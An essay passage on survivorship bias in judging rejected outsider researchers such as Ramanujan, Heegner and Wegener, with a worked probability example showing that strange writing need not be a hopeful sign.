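Ramanujan, Heegner and Wegener all met rejection before they won recognition. Their cases show that experts sometimes reject outsiders who are right, but not how often. We would know the same three names whether three in four such outsiders are eventually recognised, leaving one we have never heard of, or only three in a hundred are, leaving 97.

The mathematician Louis Mordell thought that few brilliant mathematicians could go unrecognised because, he argued, even an obscure one need only send an account of their work to a leading authority. The usual counterexample is Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. By one account, Gauss tossed the proof aside unread. But we know about Abel because other mathematicians did recognise him, so his case isn't evidence about people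 whom nobody recognised.

Stark came across Heegner's 1952 paper while working on his thesis, but interest in it grew only after Stark had solved the same problem himself. If nobody had returned to the problem, or if Stark hadn't mentioned the older paper, Heegner's proof might still be considered an amateur's failed attempt.

Looking only at successes also distorts our idea of a good outsider. Readers who know that Ramanujan and Heegner both wrote strangely might treat strange writing as a hopeful sign, even if it is more common among outsiders who are wrong. Suppose that 80 per cent of outsiders who are right write strangely, and 95 per cent of those who are wrong do too. If 1 per cent of all outsiders are right, strange writing lowers the chance that a particular author is right from 1 per cent to 0.84 per cent.

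Five of the six rows in the table come from mathematics, partly because mathematical disputes usually get resolved. In fields where evidence takes fifty years to arrive, a rejected theory is more likely to be forgotten before anyone can show that it was right. Wegener had at least published his theory in a book that went through several editions, whereas a grand theory of alignment that one fund manager reads and declines may exist only as an application in a private database.
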